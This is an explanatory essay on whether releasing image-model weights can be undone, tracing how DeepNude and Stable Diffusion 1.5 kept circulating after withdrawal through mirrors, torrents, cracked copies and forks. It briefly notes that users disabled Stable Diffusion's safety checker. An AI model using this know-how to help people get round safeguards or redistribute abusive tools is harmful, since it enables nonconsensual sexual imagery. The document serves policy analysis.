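# Withdrawn Image-Generation Models That Stayed in Circulation, and Whether Releasing Model Weights Can Be Undone

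## What withdrawing a model means and what "cannot be undone" claims

An image-generation model is software that turns a written description into a picture. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish them as files that anyone can download, and sometimes later take the files down. Since 2019, publishers have withdrawn an app that made fake nude pictures of women, one of the most popular image generators in the world, and tens of thousands of small models that imitate real people, but in each case copies kept circulating.

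The same thing happened in a recent and fairly harmless case. On 22 July 2026 Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a model for making and editing pictures, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone share the files (ComfyUI Wiki, *Mage-Flow*, 2026). The company then deleted the model's pages from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. According to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an automated digest, users responded by sharing other links to the files. One user, who had downloaded the model around 30 July, put it back on Hugging Face under a personal account. The uploader describes the files as byte-identical to that download, credits Microsoft for all of it, and offers to remove the copy if a rights holder asks.

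Microsoft had stopped distributing Mage-Flow, but people who wanted it could still get it. This matters little for a research model, but it would matter much more for hazardous weights, meaning the weights of a model that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. People arguing about such models often treat it as settled that a release cannot be undone. Whether they are right depends partly on what would count as undoing it.

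### Weights, base models and adapters

A model consists of code and weights. The code specifies the calculations the model performs, and developers often publish it. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Training sets them by running the model on many examples, and they determine what the model produces, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights. Developers store weights in files, which a computer can copy like any other file.

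Mage-Flow has about 4 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 8 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about eleven minutes. Producing weights takes far more computation. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who developed the first version of Stable Diffusion, put its training at 150,000 chip-hours on A100s, a type of data-centre chip, or about 24 days with all 256 of their chips running. Once a model has been trained, anyone else needs only bandwidth and disk space to copy it.

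Stable Diffusion is a base model, a complete model that can generate images by itself. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a base model produces and does not work without one. The most common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A base model stores its weights in large tables, and retraining a table W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns means adjusting a million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two smaller tables: B, with 1,000 rows and perhaps 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a correction the same size as W, and the model runs on W + BA. The adapter file needs to hold only B and A, which together contain 16,000 numbers, 1.6 per cent as many as W.

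In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) count LoRA among the cheaper ways to adapt a model, and they point out that making adaptation easier also makes harmful adaptation easier. A likeness model is usually an adapter trained on pictures of one real person. An adapter cannot work without its base model, but as long as a copy of the base model survives, people can keep using old adapters and training new ones.

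### Routes of withdrawal and routes of survival

A maker or host withdraws a model when it stops distributing it, whatever the reason. In the simplest case, the maker deletes its own files, as the company Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports a statement in which Runway called the step a "planned deprecation." A host can also remove files that other people uploaded, and a maker that distributes a model from its own download server can switch the server off.

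A court or regulator can also order any of these steps, although many legal measures against sexual deepfakes target something other than model files. The San Francisco city attorney's suit of August 2024 sought to shut down websites that generate nude images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a US federal law that requires the takedown of reported images. The NTIA thought that takedown requests would reach some models more effectively than others, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A court can address an order to a data-centre operator more easily than to the owner of a home computer, who is much harder to find.

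A missing page does not by itself prove that a model was withdrawn. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 model repositories (about 0.2 per cent) became inaccessible during the research, and some of those may only have been renamed.

Withdrawal works differently for models that people reach through a provider's servers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models this way between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider no longer served ten of the fifteen models named in the study, so nobody could run it again as specified. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off a user or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for any copy that someone has downloaded.

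Private disks are one of several places where downloaded copies survive. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, software that loaded it from there began to fail. Dhruv Nair, an engineer at Hugging Face, told users that their programs should still work if they had the model saved locally.

A mirror is a copy of the same file offered at another address, such as the re-upload of Mage-Flow. Mirrors let people who never had the file download it. When a user on Hugging Face's forum got an error page instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and asked for access, the reply linked to the same content at another address. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users worked together in 2025 to re-upload over 5,000 likeness models that another host had banned.

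A torrent is a file that users share directly between their computers, with no central server to switch off. It stays available as long as someone online holds a complete copy. Some developers release models this way from the start. The NTIA's example is Mistral AI, a French company that published its language model Mixtral 8x7B by torrent.

A fork is a separately maintained version developed from someone else's code or weights. Forks can outlive the original because they have their own maintainers and addresses. Hundreds of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still available on the model-sharing site Civitai just after Runway's deletion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

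People convert a model by re-saving its weights in another format, or with fewer digits per number, so that the same model runs on different or cheaper hardware. Apple converted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to its own format, and that version stayed listed after the original was gone. Mage-Flow also had repackaged versions, including one with 8 bits per weight instead of 16.

A model can be retrained even if no copy survives. Solaiman and colleagues warn that published code and detailed technical papers can help malicious actors reproduce what a developer has held back. Retraining a base model costs roughly as much as training the original, but a likeness model takes a base model, some photographs and modest computing power, so someone can recreate a person's likeness model after every copy of the first is gone.

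### Telling whether two files are the same

A withdrawn model may still circulate under a new name, and the standard tool for recognising it is the file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the method the Mage-Flow uploader used, produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. Renaming the file does not change the code, but changing a single bit of the contents produces a completely different one. Two different files are so unlikely to share a code by accident that people treat a match as proof that the files are identical.

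The Mage-Flow uploader published hashes of the re-uploaded files, so a visitor can check that the files have not changed since the uploader computed them. Showing that the files are Microsoft's also requires a hash that Microsoft or an independent downloader recorded earlier. The uploader's notes have a line for the identifier of Microsoft's original version, but it still contains the template's placeholder text. It is plausible that the files are Microsoft's, but the notes provide no evidence beyond the uploader's own claim.

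Hash matching also misses many copies. One archival re-upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5 points to two files, one of which its uploader calls hash-identical to Runway's original. The other is the same model at 16-bit precision with a short descriptive header added. An exact match would not find it, although a user would notice little difference in the pictures. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of storage, hashed all 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face and found about 1.18 million exact duplicates, often unmodified files that users had re-uploaded. It also found many files that overlap in large part without being identical. Comparing whole-file hashes misses these, so a hash count gives only a minimum number of surviving copies.

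Newer methods compare the weights themselves. *modelDNA* (2026) cites at least ten papers on traces of a model's ancestry that persist through further training, merging with other models or conversion to lower precision. Its own method reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, around 1 or 2 per cent of the file at 16-bit precision. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that hosts might use such fingerprints to recognise a harmful model after someone has altered it, but says it is still unclear how anyone would then get the model taken down as it moves from platform to platform.

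### Three claims in one

In 2024 the NTIA wrote that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights". A host can remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. Elsewhere the same report says only that it is "difficult" to "un-release" weights. The claim that a release cannot be undone has been part of arguments over releasing language models since 2019, and different sources mean different things by it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that developers lose control, because users can modify and redistribute a model beyond what the developer can see or influence.

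Someone who says that a release cannot be undone may mean that copies survive, that the public still has access, or that harmful use continues. Copies may survive on many disks without newcomers being able to find one, and even a file that anyone can find may go unused.

One meaning of "cannot be undone" is that someone still has a copy of the file after the model is withdrawn. Finding a single copy confirms this. No search can refute it, because nobody can inspect every private disk. The closest thing to contrary evidence would be a once-public model that people openly ask for over several years and nobody can produce.

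The more people download a model, the less likely it is that every copy will disappear. If n people downloaded a file and each independently keeps it with probability p, the chance that no copy survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. IEEE Spectrum reported that Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute found over 6 million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in a single month. Suppose each was by a separate person and one in 100,000 kept the file. About 60 copies would remain on average, and the chance of none remaining would be negligible. For an obscure adapter with 50 downloads and a one-in-fifty chance that each was kept, the chance of none remaining is 36 per cent. Real downloads don't fit these assumptions neatly, since programs download the same file repeatedly and archivists save files in bulk, but it is at least conceivable that every copy of an obscure model could disappear, which is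 hardly true of a famous one.

The **public access** claim is that a stranger with no special contacts can still get the file. This can be tested, and the claim would be seriously weakened if people of ordinary skill searched for withdrawn models and mostly failed, or if the share of removed models available elsewhere fell and stayed low.

Some advocates of withdrawal never aimed for more than this. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had found child sexual abuse material in the data used to train Stable Diffusion, wanted in 2023 to drive an older version of the model out of ordinary circulation. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he said in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the sharing of weights irreversible in a heading, but the text below it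 says that removal by hosts is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies that others have stored or re-uploaded. Solaiman and colleagues also think removing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious access. The people who call release irreversible and those who favour takedowns may therefore disagree less about public access than their slogans suggest.

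**Use.** The last claim is that people go on doing harm with the model. Evidence against it would be a fall in the harm traceable to that model after its withdrawal, and a larger fall than for similar models that were not withdrawn. Such evidence is hard to collect because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains, developers can neither observe what people do with public weights nor trace a given misuse back to its source.

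Substitution also makes it harder to judge what a withdrawal achieved. Ding and colleagues compare preventing AI-generated sexual images to a game of whack-a-mole, in which one model or app comes down and another takes its place. Use of a withdrawn model may then fall while the harm continues by other means. Use may also fall because users have moved to better models, not because of the withdrawal. The archivist who kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes it as several major generations behind.

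Hardware also limits use. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped home computer can provide. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta with public weights, requires at least eight data-centre chips costing about $200,000 in total, excluding servers.

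## DeepNude, 2019 to 2020

DeepNude was a desktop program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. An anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto released it in June 2019 and withdrew it four days later. He expected copies to go on circulating, and they did. Their share of the later harm is harder to establish, because other people also rebuilt and improved the program.

### From launch to sale

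The DeepNude website opened on 23 June 2019, with versions for Windows and Linux. The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) dates the launch to March, but Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* says the project appeared online some months before the app became public on 23 June. The free version put a large watermark over each picture, while the $50 version added only a "FAKE" stamp in one corner, which was easy to crop out.

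Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* made the program widely known on 26 June. Alberto told Motherboard that he had asked himself whether DeepNude could hurt someone, and reasoned that people with bad intentions could get the same result from photo-editing software. "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year," he said. After the article appeared, so many people tried to download the program that its server crashed.

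DeepNude's creator withdrew it the next day. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reports that the makers promised refunds, ruled out further versions, withdrew everyone's permission to use the program and urged people who had a copy not to share it. In a statement quoted by Cole (2019) in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, they wrote, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," and added that they did not want to be the ones selling it.

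Within five days, people were trading cracked copies, altered to run without payment. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), published on 2 July, describes hundreds of users sharing cracked versions of the $50 program, some containing malware. One chat group offering the software had more than 20,000 members. Much of this came from sellers' claims, but a day later The Verge confirmed that several copies were circulating, including one that left no watermark.

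Programmers also posted versions of the code on GitHub, a large site for sharing software. GitHub had taken down several of them by 9 July, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019). The company told Motherboard that it does not search for such material but investigates reports of abuse, and the rule it applied prohibits sexually obscene content. The removals therefore depended on someone complaining and on GitHub treating the code as obscene.

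Thalen (2019) reported in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos* that copies of the code kept spreading elsewhere after the removals. On 15 July, Tardáguila (2019), writing for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, still found the code easy to locate.

Four days later the makers put DeepNude itself up for sale. The main source for this is *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that detected manipulated media and later renamed itself Sensity. It states that the creators listed the software on an online business marketplace on 19 July for $30,000, and that an anonymous buyer bought it. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) shortens this to a sale of the licence on 19 July for $30,000, but the earlier report gives these as the listing date and the asking price.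 Neither report traces what the buyer did with the software. About three weeks before the listing, the makers had said that they did not want to make money this way.

### What the figure of 95,000 counts

Several accounts of DeepNude cite the number 95,000, sometimes as downloads and sometimes as users. The 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues gives the makers' own figures for the DeepNude website that June: 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users, most of them probably in the 24 hours after the press coverage. The 2020 report by Ajder and colleagues instead gives over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads. Ding and colleagues used "active users" again in 2026.

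The original wording supports "active users". Later accounts changed visits to visitors and users to downloads. The 2019 report attributes the active users to the website, so the figure might include people who opened the page but never obtained the program. The server was also failing under the load, so many attempts to download the program probably failed.

Nobody has published a count of complete copies, but the program would have needed only a few to survive. If one in a thousand of those active users had finished downloading it, about 95 people would have had a working copy when the website closed.

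### Why closing the download server came too late

DeepNude used an image-to-image network, which takes in one picture and returns an altered version. Alberto built it on pix2pix, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had released as open source in 2017. Pix2pix can learn, for example, to turn outlines of cats into finished pictures. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks are trained against each other. One produces pictures and the other classifies pictures as real or generated. The first improves by learning to produce pictures that the second mistakenly classifies as real.

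Alberto said he had trained the software on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women, and that several networks each did a different part of the job. He did all the training before he sold anything. Ajder and colleagues point out that the software could then process photographs of women who were not in its training data, with no further training. Unlike a likeness model, a single surviving copy of DeepNude could be used against any woman whose photograph a user could get.

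Customers downloaded the program in two parts. According to The Next Web, the first was 155 megabytes and the second was 2.1 gigabytes. The Register identified the larger part as the trained model, split into three files. After installation, the program downloaded these files once from cloud storage that the maker rented. It then kept them on the user's computer, where it worked without an internet connection.

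By 2 July the bucket was no longer active. Anyone who installed the official program after that would have had the 155 megabytes of software without the weights, and could not have produced a picture with it. People who had installed it earlier already had all three files, and the program did not have to contact the bucket again. People who shared DeepNude included the files in the package, so their copies worked for newcomers too. The three files together would take about three minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection.

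The maker had also built in light protection, probably to keep other programs from using the weights. The Register described this protection five days after the withdrawal.

Motherboard noted that DeepNude did not transmit images. Buyers may well have liked that privacy, but it also meant that Alberto had given every customer everything needed to keep using the program without him. If he had kept the weights on his own server and had customers send their photographs there, he could have stopped the program for all of them by switching off the server.

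### Surviving copies and rebuilt tools

DeepNude stayed in circulation by three routes, the simplest of which was copying. Some cracked versions differed from the original program because people had fixed bugs and removed the watermark. These changes affected the software around the model and could leave the weights exactly as Alberto had trained them. A hash of the whole package would therefore miss a cracked copy that had been changed, but hashes of the three model files would still match if nobody had altered them.

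DeepNude's author had written it in the programming language Python and converted the code into a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read. Other programmers reversed this conversion, a process called decompiling, and some wrote new versions after studying how the original behaved. According to Motherboard, one of the repositories that GitHub removed described itself as an unfinished "open-source reimplementation of DeepNude based on reverse-engineering the original". Another contained the core algorithm without the user interface.

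The third route was to run the software as a service, so customers never needed a copy. By September 2019, Ajder and colleagues had found two new websites offering an allegedly improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) found that some service platforms had cloned "a popular app" for removing clothes from pictures of women. The paper does not name the app, but DeepNude fits the description.

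A withdrawal could have affected these routes differently. A surviving copy contains the maker's original weights and exists only because someone downloaded the files before they disappeared. A rebuilt tool does the same job with new code, newly trained weights or both. Its builder needs to know that such a tool is possible and roughly how it works, and deleting files does not remove that knowledge. Many cases fall in between. New code running on Alberto's weights still depends on a surviving copy, whereas a program that borrows his design but uses newly trained weights does not. News reports from July 2019 seldom make clear which of these a given "version of DeepNude" was.

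### The Telegram bot

The best evidence of what happened next concerns an automated account, or bot, on the messaging service Telegram. Users sent it a photograph of a woman and received a fake nude. It was free, but users could pay 100 roubles (about $1.50) for credits to remove watermarks and skip the queue. The bot's software ran on someone else's servers, so users needed only a phone, whereas DeepNude had required a computer, preferably one with a good graphics processor.

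Sensity published its study of the bot in October 2020. Ajder and colleagues followed seven connected Telegram channels, counting their members and the pictures posted in them up to the end of July 2020. They examined the pictures to see what kinds of people they showed and where the original photographs seemed to come from. They also collected polls that the bot's main channel had run among its users, and looked at how the bot advertised on VK, a Russian social network.

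The researchers counted 104,852 publicly shared images. The study's summary gives this figure as approximately 104,852 women, but the body of the report shows that it is a count of photographs, which the researchers used to estimate the number of people. The estimate could be too high, because one woman may appear in several pictures. It also leaves out images that users kept private, which nobody outside could count, and the researchers thought the true number of targets was probably much higher.

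The summary also gives a growth rate of 198 per cent in three months, almost a tripling of the number of images. The report includes monthly figures for only one image channel, where the count rose 62 per cent, from 14,942 images in April 2020 to 24,168 in July. If the total comes from this channel and one other, as the report suggests, the count in the other must have roughly quadrupled. Both figures show the bot spreading quickly a year after DeepNude's withdrawal, but the higher one depends on monthly counts that the report does not include.

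The polls give a rough idea of who used the bot and why. In one, with over 7,200 responses, 70 per cent of respondents said they were in Russia or another former Soviet country. In another, 70 per cent said they mainly wanted to target private individuals, and 16 per cent said celebrities. The summary presents this second result as a share of targets, but it measures what users said they wanted to do. The polls were optional and stayed open to anyone in the channel for a year. Still, the images the researchers examined were consistent with the second poll, since most seemed to come from social media pages or private messages. Some appeared to show underage girls.

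Whether this harm was done with DeepNude depends on what the bot was running. The 2020 report says that an open-source version of DeepNude "likely" provided the bot's core function. The short online version of Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* calls the bot "an evolution" of DeepNude, and MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020) refers to "very similar technology". None of these accounts describes a comparison between the bot's weights and Alberto's. An outsider could send the bot a photograph and study the result, but could not open the files on its operator's server.

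The dates give some support to the view that the bot used DeepNude's software. The bot launched on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal. Somebody could have trained a new system in that time, or had one ready, but reusing software that was already circulating seems much more likely. The bot also launched eight days before the makers listed DeepNude for sale, so its operator did not need the licence to start. According to the 2020 report, people had reverse-engineered DeepNude and were distributing enhanced versions. By the time of the study, the bot may have relied more on these than on the files from June 2019.

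The bot was in one respect easier to stop than DeepNude. Its users had no copy of the weights, so they would all have lost access if its operator had shut it down or Telegram had blocked it. Even so, it kept running at least until the study appeared. Sensity reported its findings to Telegram, VK and law enforcement. Telegram did not respond, and Giorgio Patrini, one of the study's authors, told MIT Technology Review that he had seen no "tangible effect" on the groups. VK later said it would check for such content and block it, and Sensity added that the Italian data protection authority had opened an investigation of Telegram.

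### What the case proves

DeepNude is about as clear a case as there could be of copies surviving withdrawal. Its maker withdrew it after four days, and journalists had verified working copies within another six. It also supports the claim about public access, at least for 2019 and 2020, when people could still find original and altered versions of the software. Ajder and colleagues concluded in their 2019 report that it had been out of its creators' control from the moment they made it available to download. They called it "highly difficult" to remove from circulation, which is a little weaker than calling it impossible.

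However, DeepNude is a weak test of whether a release can be undone, because the withdrawal was late and half-hearted. The makers, as quoted by Cole, said they had expected only a few sales a month. Press coverage brought many more people, and the makers withdrew the software only after that. They then relied on asking people not to share their copies, while GitHub acted on complaints. Within a month, the makers were selling the software again. The case doesn't show how a prompt withdrawal would have gone if hosts had looked for copies and the makers had been willing to pursue people who shared them.

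The record is weakest on use. If every copy had vanished on 27 June 2019, pix2pix would still have been public, and so would the news that someone had used it for this purpose. Alberto had begun studying the basics of AI only about two years earlier, so the work did not require a research laboratory. His prediction that someone else would do it within a year looks plausible in hindsight. In 2021, HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women* described a website, launched in 2020, that had drawn more than 38 million hits since the start of 2021. Its operators said they had developed their own algorithms, and HuffPost judged the results far more advanced than DeepNude's. The operators' statement was advertising, and they may have started from someone else's code. But if it was true, deleting every copy of DeepNude would not have prevented the site.

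Surviving copies probably still mattered because they saved time. If the Telegram bot did run a version of DeepNude, its operator had a working service within two weeks without having to train a model first. In that case, a complete withdrawal might have delayed the harm by some months, perhaps up to the year that Alberto had in mind. The delay would have helped the women whom users targeted in the meantime, though it would have fallen well short of undoing the release.

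Convenience also seems to have mattered. After June 2019, anyone who wanted DeepNude itself had to find a copy, risk malware and run it on a suitable computer. The bot removed these obstacles, and its main channel had 45,615 members a year later. There is no count of people using cracked copies for comparison, so this figure is only suggestive. A witness before the Canadian parliament, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, said that nobody had been able to remove the technology completely once it became open source, but that making it less accessible would make attacks less frequent.

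### After diffusion models

From 2022, public diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise, gave people a stronger starting point than DeepNude. Ding and colleagues describe a shift from small, independently developed programs in the 2010s to larger, more powerful models in the 2020s. In April 2025, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) still listed DeepNude among the open-source models that support nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. They do not report how many of these programs relied on DeepNude. Pictures from this older group of models are often visibly fake, according to Ding and Suresh, but they can still seriously harm the women shown in them.

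Many more people use such tools now than in 2019. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, identified 181 websites that together received over 40 million unique visitors a month. That is more than 400 times the 95,464 active users that DeepNude reported for June 2019, although one figure counts visitors and the other counts active users. Traffic figures do not show whether any of these sites still uses code or weights descended from DeepNude.

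In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes posted on an anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026, and used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4 per cent of the wholly synthetic images, and Wan, a newer open model, for 66.5 per cent of the videos. The method did not work for 2,363 pictures in which someone had altered only the clothed parts of a real photograph, because the detector often classifies such pictures as genuine. These are the pictures most like DeepNude's output, so old copies of DeepNude could in principle have produced some of them. Nothing in the study suggests that they did, and Cui and colleagues note that an adapted version of Stable Diffusion can now make such pictures from a single photograph.

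## Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 to 2026

Unlike DeepNude, which had a single purpose, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a general image generator. Most people used it for ordinary pictures, but it also became the favourite of people making explicit ones. Runway, a company in New York, published it in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Someone created a page for a copy on the same site that day, and in March 2026 the most popular copy still had about 1.5 million downloads a month.

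### The dispute over its release

Runway built Stable Diffusion 1.5 on earlier work with a research group at LMU Munich, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child abuse. Stability AI, a London startup, supplied the computing power. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION compiled with money from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

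When Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the site to take it down, claiming that the release leaked Stability AI's intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, disclosed the request and asked both companies to respond publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the model stayed up.

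The thread shows how a threat of removal can encourage copying. One commenter described casually typing the command to download the whole repository while reading the argument. The comment was partly a joke, but anyone who wanted the model now had a reason to save a copy.

Another commenter quoted the licence. Runway had made version 1.5 by further training an earlier version, whose licence also covered anything derived from it. That licence gave every user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce and distribute the model, subject to the licence's other terms. If the commenter read it correctly, Runway could stop offering the file but could not cancel other people's permission to share it, as DeepNude's makers had tried to do with their software.

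### Why people kept using an old version

A commenter in the same thread predicted that filtering later versions would lead fewer people to upgrade. That is roughly what happened, although "filtering" covers several measures, most of which have no effect on a downloaded model.

Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, separate software that blocks finished pictures it classifies as explicit. According to the commenter, users of the previous version, 1.4, had quickly found out how to turn it off. Stability AI also filtered customers' prompts and the resulting images on its own service, as it described in a statement to 404 Media (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023). Those filters don't apply when someone runs the weights at home. Only filtering the training data changes the weights themselves, so only that protection stays with every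 copy of the file.

Version 1.5 had little protection of this kind. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that the makers had trained the early versions on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B. That data included sexual pictures of adults as well as pictures of children, and a model that has learned both can combine them. Stability AI used filtered data for later versions. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that these versions made harmful content much harder to produce. Many users disliked the change and stayed with the older model.

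By then users had also built a lot on version 1.5. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on it, which hobbyists had made by training it further on pictures they chose, most often to improve explicit output. There were also many adapters, including some of real people. An adapter's corrections have to fit the tables of the model it was trained on, and some of version 2's tables are different sizes, so users who switched couldn't bring their old adapters with them. Version 1.5 was also cheap to run, and Thiel said people could even train it further at home.

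### What Stanford found in the training data

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption and computed information such as how likely the image is to be explicit. It does not include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on it first has to download them. An outside tip led Thiel to ask whether some of the images were child sexual abuse material (CSAM). American law does not allow researchers to look at such material, so his team needed a method that did not require seeing it.

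*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several kinds of matching. Thiel's team first sent the addresses of the entries most likely to be a problem to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which, unlike a file hash, changes little when someone resizes or re-saves a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, then checked the matches.

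The dataset includes a numerical description of each image, which the team used to find entries similar to the confirmed matches. This gave them hundreds of thousands more addresses to scan. For images with no PhotoDNA match, the team used a classifier built by Thorn and passed its top results to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared the exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

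The team found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. Thiel thought the real number was higher, because around 30 per cent of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what they had found.

It is less clear how much these images contributed to what the model can do. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says their presence does not necessarily have a drastic influence on the output beyond the model's ability to combine separate concepts, though it "likely does still exert influence". Thiel was more worried about repeated copies of the same picture, because they could make a model reproduce a particular victim. Still, removing every abuse image from the training data probably would not have prevented Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing such material.

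The report also said that models based on version 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*. The advice covers the thousands of derivatives as well as Runway's original, and "where feasible" implies that some distribution would continue. O'Brien and Hadero described the aim as making the older version disappear from all but "the darkest corners of the internet".

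Many people already had the model on their own machines, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the same reporters, "We can't take that back." Those copies did not rule out Thiel's more modest goal of ending downloads from legitimate sites.

### The dataset comes down and goes back up

On 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, LAION took down LAION-5B and the derivatives it could reach. In a notice that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it had only ever distributed links, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

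If LAION had simply published a new version of the dataset without the links to abuse images, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of those links. Thiel raised this problem with Hendrix and doubted that trimming the dataset was a good idea at all.

On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset with about 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024). It had checked the old dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces abuse images online, as well as hashes from Thiel, and found 2,236 links to remove. LAION also removed at least 65 million other entries so that anyone comparing the two versions could not easily pick out the suspect links, which were outnumbered about 29,000 to one.

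LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands of such links. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images that LAION's partners already knew about. LAION also argued that more than half of the links were probably dead. That matters for someone downloading the images today, but much less for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its makers had collected their training images by 2022, when more of the links would have worked.

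The original LAION-5B dataset also stayed in circulation after its withdrawal. While preparing its case study in 2024, Thorn searched Hugging Face and found what appeared to be a copy, open to any user with a confirmed email address. Thorn reported it to Hugging Face, which contacted the uploader and later disabled access. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that it is hard to stop the distribution of open datasets with no central host. This copy did have a host, which cooperated, but nobody knows how many private copies remain.

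Nothing comparable happened to the model for eight months. At the end of December 2023, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no site that had removed a model because of the report, although "the majority of the harm is really in the models".

### The deletion of 29 August 2024

Before the deletion, pressure came from two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner. In May 2024, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy approached Thorn about working together, and Harris and Willner were planning an essay on the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thorn advised them for several months and gave them an early copy of its case study in August. Harris and Willner then asked the companies involved why the model was still available.

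Hugging Face did not answer Harris and Willner directly. Its spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, told them that the company does not tolerate CSAM and encourages people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion. Runway did not reply. The day before their essay appeared in IEEE Spectrum, Harris and Willner found that the model was gone. Tousignant said Hugging Face had not taken it down and suggested they ask Runway, which again did not respond.

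Harris and Willner wrote that the removal was "seemingly in response to our questions". According to ABC News, Runway instead described it to the Associated Press as a planned deprecation of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, and did not mention abuse.

Both accounts have some support. According to a user's list of models, aaaaxaaaa's *stable*, stored at the start of August 2024, Runway had last updated the model's page on 23 August 2023, so the company had left it alone for a year. But that doesn't explain why Runway chose that week to delete one of the most downloaded image generators in the world. If Runway had only wanted to stop maintaining the model, it could have marked the page as out of date and left the files there. Thorn thought Runway had probably acted because of the outreach, but added that nobody had confirmed this. The questions may also have sped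 up a clean-up that Runway already had in mind.

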